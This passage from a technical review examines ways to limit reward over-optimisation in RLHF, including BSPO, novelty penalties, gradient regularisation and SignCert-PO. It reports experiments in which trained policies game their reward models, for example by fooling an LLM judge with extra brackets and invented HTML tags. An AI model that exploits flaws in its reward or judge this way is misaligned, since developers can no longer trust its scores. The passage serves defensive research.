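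Even without bias, the theorem guarantees little for an ensemble of practical size. The gap also depends on a constant that can be as large as $e^{2R/\lambda}/\lambda$ for scores between $-R$ and $R$, which is about five billion when $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The theorem covers only averaging, without subtracting anything for disagreement, and the paper's experiments don't test ensembles.

Estimating uncertainty from a single model's last layer doesn't avoid the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a method like AdvPO accounts for the limited number of comparisons but not for faults in the features the network learned during pretraining. If the network gives nonsense the same embedding as a good answer, the two receive the same score and the same uncertainty.

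### Disagreement and quality

Subtracting uncertainty is most useful if disagreement between reward models reliably marks bad responses. Bukharin and colleagues checked this before building Adv-RM. They trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold model, then measured the correlation between a response's uncertainty and its gold score. The correlation was only −0.05 on ordinary responses from the supervised model, but −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy, where uncertainty was much higher. They conclude that subtracting uncertainty during policy training may mostly add noise when responses are familiar, but that very high uncertainty is a useful warning.

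These numbers support only limited conclusions because it is unclear what the researchers measured. The paper uses one symbol both for plain disagreement and for the weighted difference $r_1 - w\,r_2$ that drives the adversarial search. Plain disagreement seems more likely, because with a weight of 10 the weighted difference would be little more than the second model's score with its sign reversed, and a correlation of −0.05 would then mean that the second model hardly tracked quality.

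The −0.70 also comes from a sample produced by Adv-RM's search, which rewards very low second scores, so greater disagreement in that sample nearly always means a lower second score. If the first model instead underrated a response, disagreement would not be a sign of poor quality.

Finally, subtracting an uncertainty estimate can be justified even if uncertainty is unrelated to quality. Among responses that are equally good on average, selecting the highest scores favours those the proxy overrates, and the overrating is greater where the proxy's errors are larger. Subtracting the estimate corrects for this. A better test would check whether uncertainty predicts how much the proxy overrates the responses that optimisation selects.

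Zhang and colleagues came closer to this by comparing uncertainty with the gap between proxy and gold scores during PPO. The correlation was extremely high for their last-layer estimate and for an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but not for an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models.

| Source of uncertainty | Anthropic HH | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
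| Three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

These figures appear to compare averages taken at successive points in training. Both the uncertainty and the gap tend to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, so a high correlation shows that uncertainty can signal when a run is going wrong. A deduction for each response needs uncertainty to identify which of two responses to the same prompt is overrated, which the correlation doesn't establish. This may be why correlations near 1 and a correlation near zero can both be correct.

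### Penalising only the most doubtful outputs

If moderate disagreement is mostly noise and extreme disagreement is informative, the penalty could apply only to extreme cases. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators trained with GRPO, applying the KL penalty only to the images with the most suspicious scores, about 10% of each batch.

To find these images, GARDO compares the proxy with two auxiliary reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. For each of the three models, it computes the share of the batch that an image outscores. The uncertainty is the proxy's share minus the average of the auxiliary models' shares. If an image outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The shares are comparable even though the three models score images on different scales. An image that the proxy rates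 lower than the others do has negative uncertainty and is never suspicious.

GARDO also resets the reference model to the current policy when the two have drifted too far apart or after a set number of steps, so the penalty doesn't hold the policy near its original state. To favour variety, it adjusts the advantages of above-average images according to how much each differs from the others for the same prompt.

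He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies. One measured whether text in the image was legible and correct. The other, GenEval, measured whether the image had the right objects, colours and positions. HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, provides an outside check.

| Training | Text proxy | HPSv3 | GenEval proxy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
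| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the variety adjustment | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the proxy scores of training without a penalty while losing much less quality. On the text task, it kept HPSv3 at its starting level. On GenEval, HPSv3 still fell below that level, whereas the ordinary KL penalty raised it, so GARDO's higher proxy score came with some loss of quality. A good part of the improvement came from the variety adjustment rather than the selective penalty. The version without that adjustment still resets the reference model, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the selective penalty from that of the resets.

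Another test suggests that GARDO still lets the generator learn new abilities. After training with GARDO on images of one to nine objects, the generator drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time. The rate was 28% after training without a KL penalty, 9% after training with a KL penalty of weight 0.04 on every image, and 1% before training.

GARDO's uncertainty differs from an ensemble's because its three models measure different things. An image can have legible text and still be ugly, in which case the text proxy is accurate but incomplete. The auxiliary models add information about what people want that the proxy lacks, so they may be less likely to share its errors than five copies trained on the same data. The method does depend on having suitable auxiliary models, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge. They also report better Aesthetic and ImageReward scores, but the method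 also uses these two models to choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is the fairer measure.

A developer can also respond to high uncertainty by getting a more accurate score instead of lowering the existing one. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2026 method that sends cases to a stronger language model for judgement when the reward model's uncertainty is high. An unusual but excellent response could then keep its high score if the stronger model judges it correctly.

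## Detecting unfamiliar responses and lowering their value

An ensemble can't flag a response that all its members overrate. A developer can instead measure how closely a response resembles familiar data, regardless of its reward scores, and lower its value if the resemblance is weak. The two approaches overlap somewhat. For example, the last-layer uncertainty estimate of Zhang and colleagues is high when few training responses have similar embeddings.

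### Which tokens the preference data support

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure familiarity one token at a time. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), trains a language model to predict each next token in the preference dataset. They call its predictions the behaviour policy and write $\beta(a\mid s)$ for the probability of token $a$ after the text $s$.

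In the theory, a token is supported if this probability is above zero. A language model never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the cut-off is 0.0001. A single token below the cut-off makes the whole response unsupported.

One network supplies both the reward and the behaviour policy. It has the same two output layers as GRM, and its training minimises

$$L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\beta(a_t\mid x, a_{<t})\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

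GRM uses the text loss only to preserve the network's features, while BSPO also uses the predictions themselves. The extra loss hardly changed the accuracy of the reward.

Dai and colleagues ran ordinary PPO three times to check whether unsupported tokens signal errors in the reward. They paired each response the policy wrote with one from the initial model. When the policy's response was supported, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs, about as often as on its test set. When it was unsupported, agreement fell to 58% to 62%. Optimisation, rather than unfamiliarity, may explain some of this difference, because unsupported responses became more common late in training, when the policy had had more time to exploit the proxy.

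### Lowering the value of unsupported tokens

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the predicted final reward after adding token $a$ to the text $s$, and $s'$ the text that results. BSPO changes PPO's usual definition of this value only for unsupported tokens:

$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_\beta(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \beta(a\mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

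Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. In the experiments, the value function learned to predict −15 immediately after an unsupported token.

Suppose the policy has written half an answer and is equally likely to continue with token A or token B. A is supported and leads to a final score of 2, while B is unsupported and leads to an inflated score of 6. If we ignore the discount, the half-written answer has an ordinary value of 4, and training makes B more likely. Under BSPO, B has a value of −15 and the half-written answer has a value of (2 − 15)/2 = −6.5, so training makes A more likely. Once the policy has stopped writing B, the half-written answer has a value of 2 under both definitions.

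Dai and colleagues prove that $Q_\beta$ equals the ordinary value for every supported token if the policy never writes unsupported ones. For other policies, they prove only that $Q_\beta$ is no higher than the ordinary value. In the example, while the policy still writes B, any supported token that leads to the half-written answer also gets too low a value.

### What the theorem guarantees

According to the main theorem, if a policy always switches to the token with the highest $Q_\beta$, its expected reward rises with every update until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof first shows that the update never selects an unsupported token, because such tokens have the lowest possible value. $Q_\beta$ is then the ordinary value function, and choosing the token with the highest ordinary value is well known to improve the policy.

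The paper states the theorem for any starting policy, but the proof treats the two value functions as equal from the start, which requires a policy that already avoids unsupported tokens. The first update produces such a policy, so the guarantee applies from the second update on. The proof also assumes that the values are exact and that training reaches every possible partial response. PPO estimates values from samples and makes small updates, so the theorem describes an idealised version of BSPO.

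More importantly, the theorem uses the proxy reward, so BSPO would find the supported policy that the proxy scores highest. That policy is the best one only if the proxy ranks supported responses correctly. In the test above, the proxy misranked about a quarter of the pairs of supported responses.

### BSPO in experiments

Dai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, used it to relabel 30,000 comparisons, and trained proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the relabeled data. Using Alpaca-7B as the policy, they compared BSPO with PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that keeps the proxy reward below a chosen limit, and two conservative rules for an ensemble of four reward models.

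BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward kept rising along with the proxy reward. As most of the other methods overoptimised, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply, while under BSPO it stayed low. BSPO also remained stable at KL divergences where PPO with a KL penalty had already begun to decline. The published algorithm still includes a KL penalty, so BSPO can supplement that safeguard.

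In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original preference data and had GPT-4o judge the policies. The table shows how often each policy beat the initial model.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO on the lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test did not include PPO with a KL penalty, the comparison a developer would most want. Results elsewhere are less consistent. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found that BSPO did worse than ordinary training in two of six settings in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*.

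### From a novelty bonus to a novelty penalty

Best-of-N sampling has no value function to change, but a developer can lower the scores of unfamiliar responses directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this by reversing random network distillation, an exploration technique from reinforcement learning. In that technique, an agent trains a predictor network to match the output of a second network that never changes. The predictor is accurate in situations like those the agent has already seen and inaccurate in new ones, so rewarding the agent for the predictor's error encourages it to explore.

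Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, subtracted such a bonus instead of adding it, so that an agent learning from fixed data would stay close to that data. They based the bonus on the error of a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and their method was competitive with leading methods on simulated robots. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) points out that subtracting the bonus only from the recorded rewards would have little effect, because the error is close to zero for recorded actions. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it applies the penalty to newly sampled responses.

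The best-of-N method, called caution, works as follows:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy to a set of training prompts. No labels are necessary.
2. Pass them through the frozen reward model and record the hidden state $T(x,y)$ after its tenth layer.
3. Train a smaller network $P(x,y)$ to predict that hidden state, by minimising the squared error.
4. For a new prompt, draw $N$ responses and select the one with the highest value of

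$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2.$$

Caution treats a response as familiar if it resembles the policy's usual responses, while BSPO compares it with the reward model's training data. The two criteria are similar only if the reward model was trained on responses like the policy's.

In the experiments, the researchers rescaled the reward and the error to a standard deviation of one. They used $\lambda = 1$ to mean the penalty alone, so they evidently took a weighted average, with weight $1-\lambda$ on the reward. The best $\lambda$ was about 0.8. At that value, a response whose error is one standard deviation higher needs a reward four standard deviations higher to compensate.

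### A comparison with normally distributed responses

The paper also compares caution with ordinary best-of-N in a simplified mathematical model. Each response is a list of normally distributed features, and only a few of these affect its true reward. The proxy weights the relevant features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. Let $a$ be the standard deviation of the true reward, $b$ that of the proxy's error, and $M_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of $N$ responses then has an expected true reward of $aM_N$, while ordinary best-of-N obtains

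$$\frac{aM_N}{\sqrt{1 + b^2/a^2}}.$$

This is 71% of the achievable reward if $b = a$ and 32% if $b = 3a$, regardless of $N$. Since $M_N$ grows with $N$, drawing more responses always helps in this model, so it cannot reproduce the decline seen in experiments.

For caution, suppose the novelty signal measures the length of a response's irrelevant part to within an error of $\varepsilon$. If $\lambda$ is at least as large as the length of the proxy's mistaken weights, the deduction always cancels the proxy's error, and no response can score more than $\lambda\varepsilon$ above its true reward. Caution can then miss the best response only by underrating it. Because quality doesn't depend on the irrelevant features, the best response is on average no more unusual in them than any other. The expected loss is therefore at most

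$$\lambda\big(\sqrt{T} + 2\varepsilon\big),$$

where $T$ is the total variance of the irrelevant features. (The paper multiplies $\sqrt T$ by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is correct only for a single irrelevant feature.) This limit stays fixed while the achievable reward grows, so caution eventually obtains almost all of it.

That may take an impossibly large $N$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and there are 100 irrelevant features with a variance of 1, of which the proxy misuses only one. The limit on the loss is then 10. The best of 512 responses has an expected true reward of only about 3.0, so the limit guarantees nothing. Ordinary best-of-N obtains about 2.2. By an approximate calculation, caution with $\lambda = 1$ obtains only 1.9, because the deduction depends on all 100 features and mostly adds noise.

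The proof also requires that the predictor's training responses don't vary at all in the irrelevant features, while the responses it later scores do. In the experiments, both came from the same policy. In the paper's linear version, a predictor trained on responses like those it later scores would learn to match the target everywhere, and the novelty signal would disappear. The real predictors showed a milder form of this problem. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones, but selection with them was less accurate (78.4% to 80.2% at the largest $N$, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%).

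### Results as N grows

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy and a small OpenAssistant reward model. The researchers trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers, first at the best $N$ and then at $N = 512$.

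| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is the relative improvement of caution's peak over the ordinary method's result at $N = 512$. When both methods use 512 responses, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

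On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward. The reward model was evidently doing more harm than good there, so these results are stronger evidence against that reward model than for caution. Predicting the output of a random network, as in the original exploration technique, worked much less well than predicting the reward model's features. On GSM8K, with 512 responses and $\lambda = 0.8$, the random network scored 74.9% and the reward model's features scored 81.0%.

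Much of the gain may have come from formatting. The prompt told the policy to put its final answer after a particular marker, and the researchers acknowledge that the penalty filters out answers that don't. The wrong, badly formatted answer mentioned earlier fell from first to 996th out of 1,000 under caution. On another problem, a correct, properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Simply rejecting badly formatted answers might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the researchers didn't test this.

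### A bad response made of familiar tokens

Neither method can detect a response that is wrong in a familiar way. If an answer recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine in ordinary medical language, every token's probability may be well above BSPO's cut-off, so the answer's value depends entirely on the reward model. With caution, the score also depends on the reward model alone when a wrong answer has the usual format and style.

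BSPO's cut-off also doesn't account for the combined effect of many unlikely tokens. A 300-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.001 is fully supported, although the probability of the whole response is $10^{-900}$. If each token had a probability of 0.3, it would be about $10^{-157}$. Repetitive text can also pass the cut-off, because language models tend to predict that a repeated phrase will continue.

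BSPO also does not limit how often the policy uses a supported pattern, such as the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues' policies came to overuse. Their data contained some lists, so the tokens that begin one would normally be supported, and BSPO would allow the same shift toward lists. Caution, too, scores each response separately, so it would be unlikely to penalise a typical list.

### A good response of an unfamiliar kind

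Suppose the policy finds a better way to solve a problem, using a method or notation that isn't in the preference data. If a token in that solution falls below the cut-off, BSPO gives it the lowest possible value, and a high score for the finished answer can't offset this. BSPO therefore can't learn a policy better than the theorem's best supported policy.

Under caution, a good but unfamiliar answer can still win if its reward is high enough, but this is difficult at a weight of 0.8, where it takes four units of reward to offset one unit of unfamiliarity. The experiments can't show how often caution rejects good unfamiliar answers, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched a known result, and unfamiliar formatting was itself a fault. A fairer test would include correct answers in several styles, only some of which were in the predictor's training data.

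Unfamiliar prompts affect the two methods differently. Dai and colleagues warn that every suitable response to such a prompt may be unfamiliar to the reward model. BSPO could then assign the same low value to good and bad continuations. Caution compares responses to a single prompt, so if the prompt raises all their errors equally, the ranking doesn't change. This may help explain why a predictor trained on school mathematics was still useful on BigBench-Hard.

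### Hard thresholds and graded penalties

BSPO's hard threshold does not distinguish among familiar tokens. Tokens with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.5 both keep their full value, while one with a probability of 0.00009 gets the minimum. The policy can therefore choose freely among supported responses. BSPO worked well with cut-offs from 0.0001 down to 0.000001, but improved more slowly at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest cut-off rejected some good tokens and the lowest admitted some unfamiliar ones. The value assigned to unsupported tokens mattered less than the cut-off, with similar results from −10 to −25.

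A graded penalty has no such boundary, but it also affects familiar responses. If two familiar responses have equally reliable scores, the penalty favours the more typical one. A sufficiently inflated score can also outweigh the penalty.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies a graded penalty during policy training. It uses the compressed code $z$ that InfoRM produces for each response, together with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the codes for the supervised model's responses. Training maximises

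$$r(x,y) - \gamma\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the weight of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to the normal variation in that direction. A shift of 1 counts as a distance of 1 where the standard deviation is 1, but as 10 where it is 0.1.

GPT-4 judged responses from Llama2-7B policies trained on InfoRM's rewards with either this distance penalty or a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, the distance penalty won 57% of comparisons and the KL penalty won 13%, with the rest ties. On harmlessness prompts, the margin was only 30% to 24%. Against InfoRM without any penalty, the distance penalty won by a small margin on helpfulness (28% to 24%) and a large one on harmlessness (39% to 16%).

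A developer can also use the same distance to set a threshold. If the codes are normally distributed, the developer can calculate the distance that only 1% of the supervised model's responses should exceed, and flag responses beyond it. The paper uses the share of flagged responses to monitor training and decide when to stop. A developer could also combine the two approaches by starting a graded penalty only beyond that distance. Most of the familiar responses would then go unpenalized, and an unusual response could still outscore them if its reward before the penalty were high enough.

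## Correcting for fragile rewards during policy training

BSPO and caution mark down responses that look unfamiliar. Two methods from 2026 instead measure a reward's fragility, or how easily a small change to the policy or the reward model would alter it. Both leave the reward model unchanged and adjust how the policy learns from its scores. Gradient regularisation steers the policy away from regions where its average reward changes steeply. Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO) gives a response less weight if a slight change to the reward model would turn a favourable score into an unfavourable one, or the reverse.

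### Penalising steep rewards

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, starts from the idea that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where one response scores high and slightly different ones do not. Let $J(\phi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$. Gradient regularisation maximises

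$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2.$$

The length of the gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how fast the average reward can change as the parameters change. A penalty on this length replaces the KL penalty, so the policy can move far from the reference model as long as the reward changes gradually along the way.

The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, however sharp the peak is, so the penalty acts only on the slopes around it. This can still keep the policy away from sharp peaks, because training moves in noisy steps and rarely stays exactly at the top.

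Computing the gradient of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so the researchers estimate it from two ordinary gradients. The algorithm computes the reward gradient $g_1$, moves the parameters slightly downhill by $\varepsilon g_1$, and computes the gradient $g_2$ there. It then returns to the original parameters and updates them in the direction

$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1).$$

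This is the version in the paper's pseudocode. The paper's equations give the second term half the weight.

Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the slope of the reward is 2, and $\gamma$ is three times $\varepsilon$. If the slope at the lower point is 1.8, the reward is getting steeper, as it would at the foot of a spike. The update is then 2 + 3 × (1.8 − 2) = 1.4, so the policy climbs more slowly than it would without the penalty. If the slope at the lower point is 2.2, the reward is levelling off, and the update grows to 2.6, so the policy climbs faster.

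In the paper's mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were equal, so the update was $g_2$. This is very close to sharpness-aware minimisation, an older technique for finding flat optima in supervised learning. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also applies that technique to language models, using rewards from automatic checks of the answer. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) takes a similar approach for image generators, perturbing both the images and the model's parameters so that training follows a flattened version of the reward.

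The second gradient adds little time because the algorithm reuses the responses it has already sampled. In one set of experiments, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularisation and 0.06 without it.

### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that a flat optimum makes the proxy reward more accurate on the policy's own responses. Their theory treats a response as a list of continuous numbers. The policy produces a mean response, which depends on its parameters, and adds normally distributed noise $Z$ of a fixed size. The argument has three steps:

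1. The penalty favours flat optima, where changing the parameters by any amount up to some radius lowers the average reward by at most a small amount $\hat L$.
2. Changing the parameters shifts the mean response. At a flat optimum, the average reward therefore also changes little when all the responses shift by up to some distance $D$, which makes it unlikely that two similar responses have very different scores.
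3. If the true reward is Lipschitz with constant $L$, two responses within a distance $\delta$ differ in quality by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy scores differ by more than that, the proxy must be wrong about them.

The second step needs one more assumption, that the slope of the proxy reward changes at a rate of at most $B$. The slope at the mean response is then at most

$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{BD}{2} + B\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

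Call a pair of responses sharp if they lie within $\delta$ of each other but their scores differ by more than $K$. When $K/\delta$ exceeds $G$, at least one response in a sharp pair must lie farther than $r = (K/\delta - G)/B$ from the mean. The probability of drawing a sharp pair is therefore at most $2P(\|Z\| > r)$. (The paper gives only an upper limit for $D$, while the argument needs a lower one. This follows from another of its assumptions, that the parameters can shift the mean response in any direction.)

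For the third step, the paper proves that whenever $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, sharp pairs raise the Bradley-Terry loss above that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

Suppose that one in ten pairs is sharp, with $K = 2$ and $L\delta = 0.1$. On those pairs, the scores imply a preference of at least 88%, although the true preference is at most 52.5%. The excess loss is at least 2 × 0.356² × 0.1, or about 0.025.

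This is a lower limit on the error, so removing every sharp pair removes only one source of error. The guarantee also depends heavily on the assumption about $B$. Even at a perfectly flat optimum, $G$ can't fall below $B\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$. A reward with sudden spikes has a large $B$, so the guarantee is weakest for the rewards that the method is meant to handle.

Applying the argument to language models is harder still, because text has no obvious measure of distance. The researchers suggest using the distance between the model's hidden states, which might reflect meaning. They acknowledge that in a reasoning task, where only one answer in one format may be correct, the true reward could differ sharply between very similar responses.

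### Resetting the reference model

The researchers first tested their theory with an indirect form of gradient regularisation called reference resets. As in GARDO, the current policy periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty, every 200 steps in most of the experiments. Ordinary gradient descent already tends mildly toward flat regions, but mainly late in training, after the reward has stopped rising. Training therefore has to continue past that point before each reset.

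In a run with Pythia-1B on the TL;DR summaries, the gradient norm jumped after each reset, while the reward rose quickly, and fell once the reward levelled off. Sharpness, measured as the largest loss of reward among 32 random changes to the policy's parameters, fell with it. So did the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses, which a gold reward model had labelled. This fits the theory, although all three measures could also follow the stage of training without one causing another.

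Resets raised the win rate against human summaries in three of four settings, as judged by the gold model.

| Policy | KL penalty with a fixed reference | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A simpler explanation would be that resets just weaken the KL penalty. If every stage reached its best policy, the result after $k$ stages would be

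$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

which is also the best policy for a single run with the weight $\lambda/k$. But no fixed weight matched the gold scores that Pythia-1B reached with resets. Lowering the weight to $\lambda/k$ at each stage while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much. The route to the final policy evidently matters. It is less clear that flatness is the reason, because resets also hold the policy near the good region that the previous stage found. The researchers offer this explanation themselves for why the schedule of falling weights did worse.

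### Experiments with explicit regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues then compared the explicit penalty with the alternatives on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and also judged the final answers against reference answers. The table shows win rates for Qwen2.5 policies of three sizes.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
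|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation's lead over the KL penalty is largest for the 3-billion-parameter policy, at 6.4 points. At that size, the researchers tried only two weights for the KL penalty and one for gradient regularisation, so a finer search could change the margin in either direction. At 1.5 billion parameters, they ran the whole procedure three times, including reward model training. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Resets beat both methods when the most accurate of the three reward models was used. All of these runs used early stopping, so they compare the best policies each method found and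 don't show how long each method can delay a collapse.

The gains were larger when a language model provided the reward. The researchers trained policies on GSM8K's school-level word problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. For comparison, they trained other policies with a rule that checked the answer directly. In both cases, the policy could earn up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 more for correct formatting.

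| Reward and policy | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Policies in these runs learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12.3 points. The comparison slightly favours gradient regularisation because the researchers tried two learning rates for it and apparently only one for the KL penalty, though they reused the weights of both penalties from earlier experiments without tuning them.

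Gradient regularisation can also make up for a weaker judge. With it, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy did as well under the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as under a 4-billion-parameter judge without regularisation. The two runs took about the same time, 84 and 88 minutes.

Some of the benefit has little to do with errors in the reward. Accuracy also rose with the rule-based reward, where a correct answer is hard to fake. On MATH, a set of harder problems, gradient regularisation raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. The researchers call the neglect of hard questions a form of reward hacking. More stable training seems a simpler explanation for the improvement, since the policy earned most of its reward in these runs by answering correctly.

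Two of the paper's tests also suggest that the practical method does more than approximate the penalty in the formula. Under the formula, the second gradient should use new responses from the shifted policy. When the researchers did this with Pythia-1B on the summaries, the best win rate across four values of $\gamma$ was 53.0%, compared with 58.4% for reused responses. They normally shift only the parameters of the network's inner layers, and shifting all parameters gave a win rate of at best 53.6%. They attribute the lower win rates to noisier gradients and less stable training. They ran each setting only once.

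### Flat but wrong

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that their method may favour a flat region where the proxy reward is wrong. Suppose a reward model gives five extra points to any answer written as a list. A policy that always writes lists keeps the bonus when its parameters change slightly, so its reward stays flat. Gradient regularisation could even push the policy towards such a region, and a developer who watched the length of the gradient for signs of hacking would see nothing wrong. The researchers didn't observe this and know of no proxy rewards with this property, but the lists and ever longer summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found seem plausible candidates.

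A language model can also shrink its gradient by becoming nearly certain of one response, even if the reward isn't flat. Suppose it chooses between two responses whose rewards differ by 5. The slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds is $5p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better-scoring response. The slope is 1.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.05 at $p = 0.99$, although the difference in reward is still 5. The theory excludes this case by fixing the amount of noise in the policy, but that amount isn't fixed in a real language model.

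Other work supports the link between reward hacking and unusual training dynamics but doesn't settle whether flatness is the right signal. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a forum post, reports that agents that had learned to exploit a faulty reward in a simple setting were in sharp regions of parameter space. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* finds that the main directions of the parameter updates change much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. Its remedy restricts each gradient to directions taken from a reference free of hacking. This doesn't depend on flatness, but the developer needs such a reference.

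### Judgements that a small change would reverse

Ono and colleagues' SignCert-PO measures fragility separately for each response. If an error in the reward model makes a bad response's advantage positive, GRPO reinforces the response instead of suppressing it.

The method perturbs only the reward head, the last layer of the reward model, which multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a weight vector $w$. For a group of responses to the same prompt, with $\bar h$ as their average hidden state, the advantage of response $j$ is

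$$A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar h).$$

Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\varepsilon$ changes this advantage by at most $\varepsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst value among all reward heads within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one. For a positive advantage that is the lowest value, and for a negative one the highest. Both cases give the same rule:

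$$\tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)A_j.$$

The radius also equals the length of $w$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$, so a response's distance from the others doesn't by itself affect the radius. An unusual response has a small radius only if most of what makes it unusual barely affects its score.

Suppose the hidden state has two features, $w$ is (1, 0) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The policy has written four responses.

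| Response | $h_j - \bar h$ | Advantage | Radius | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
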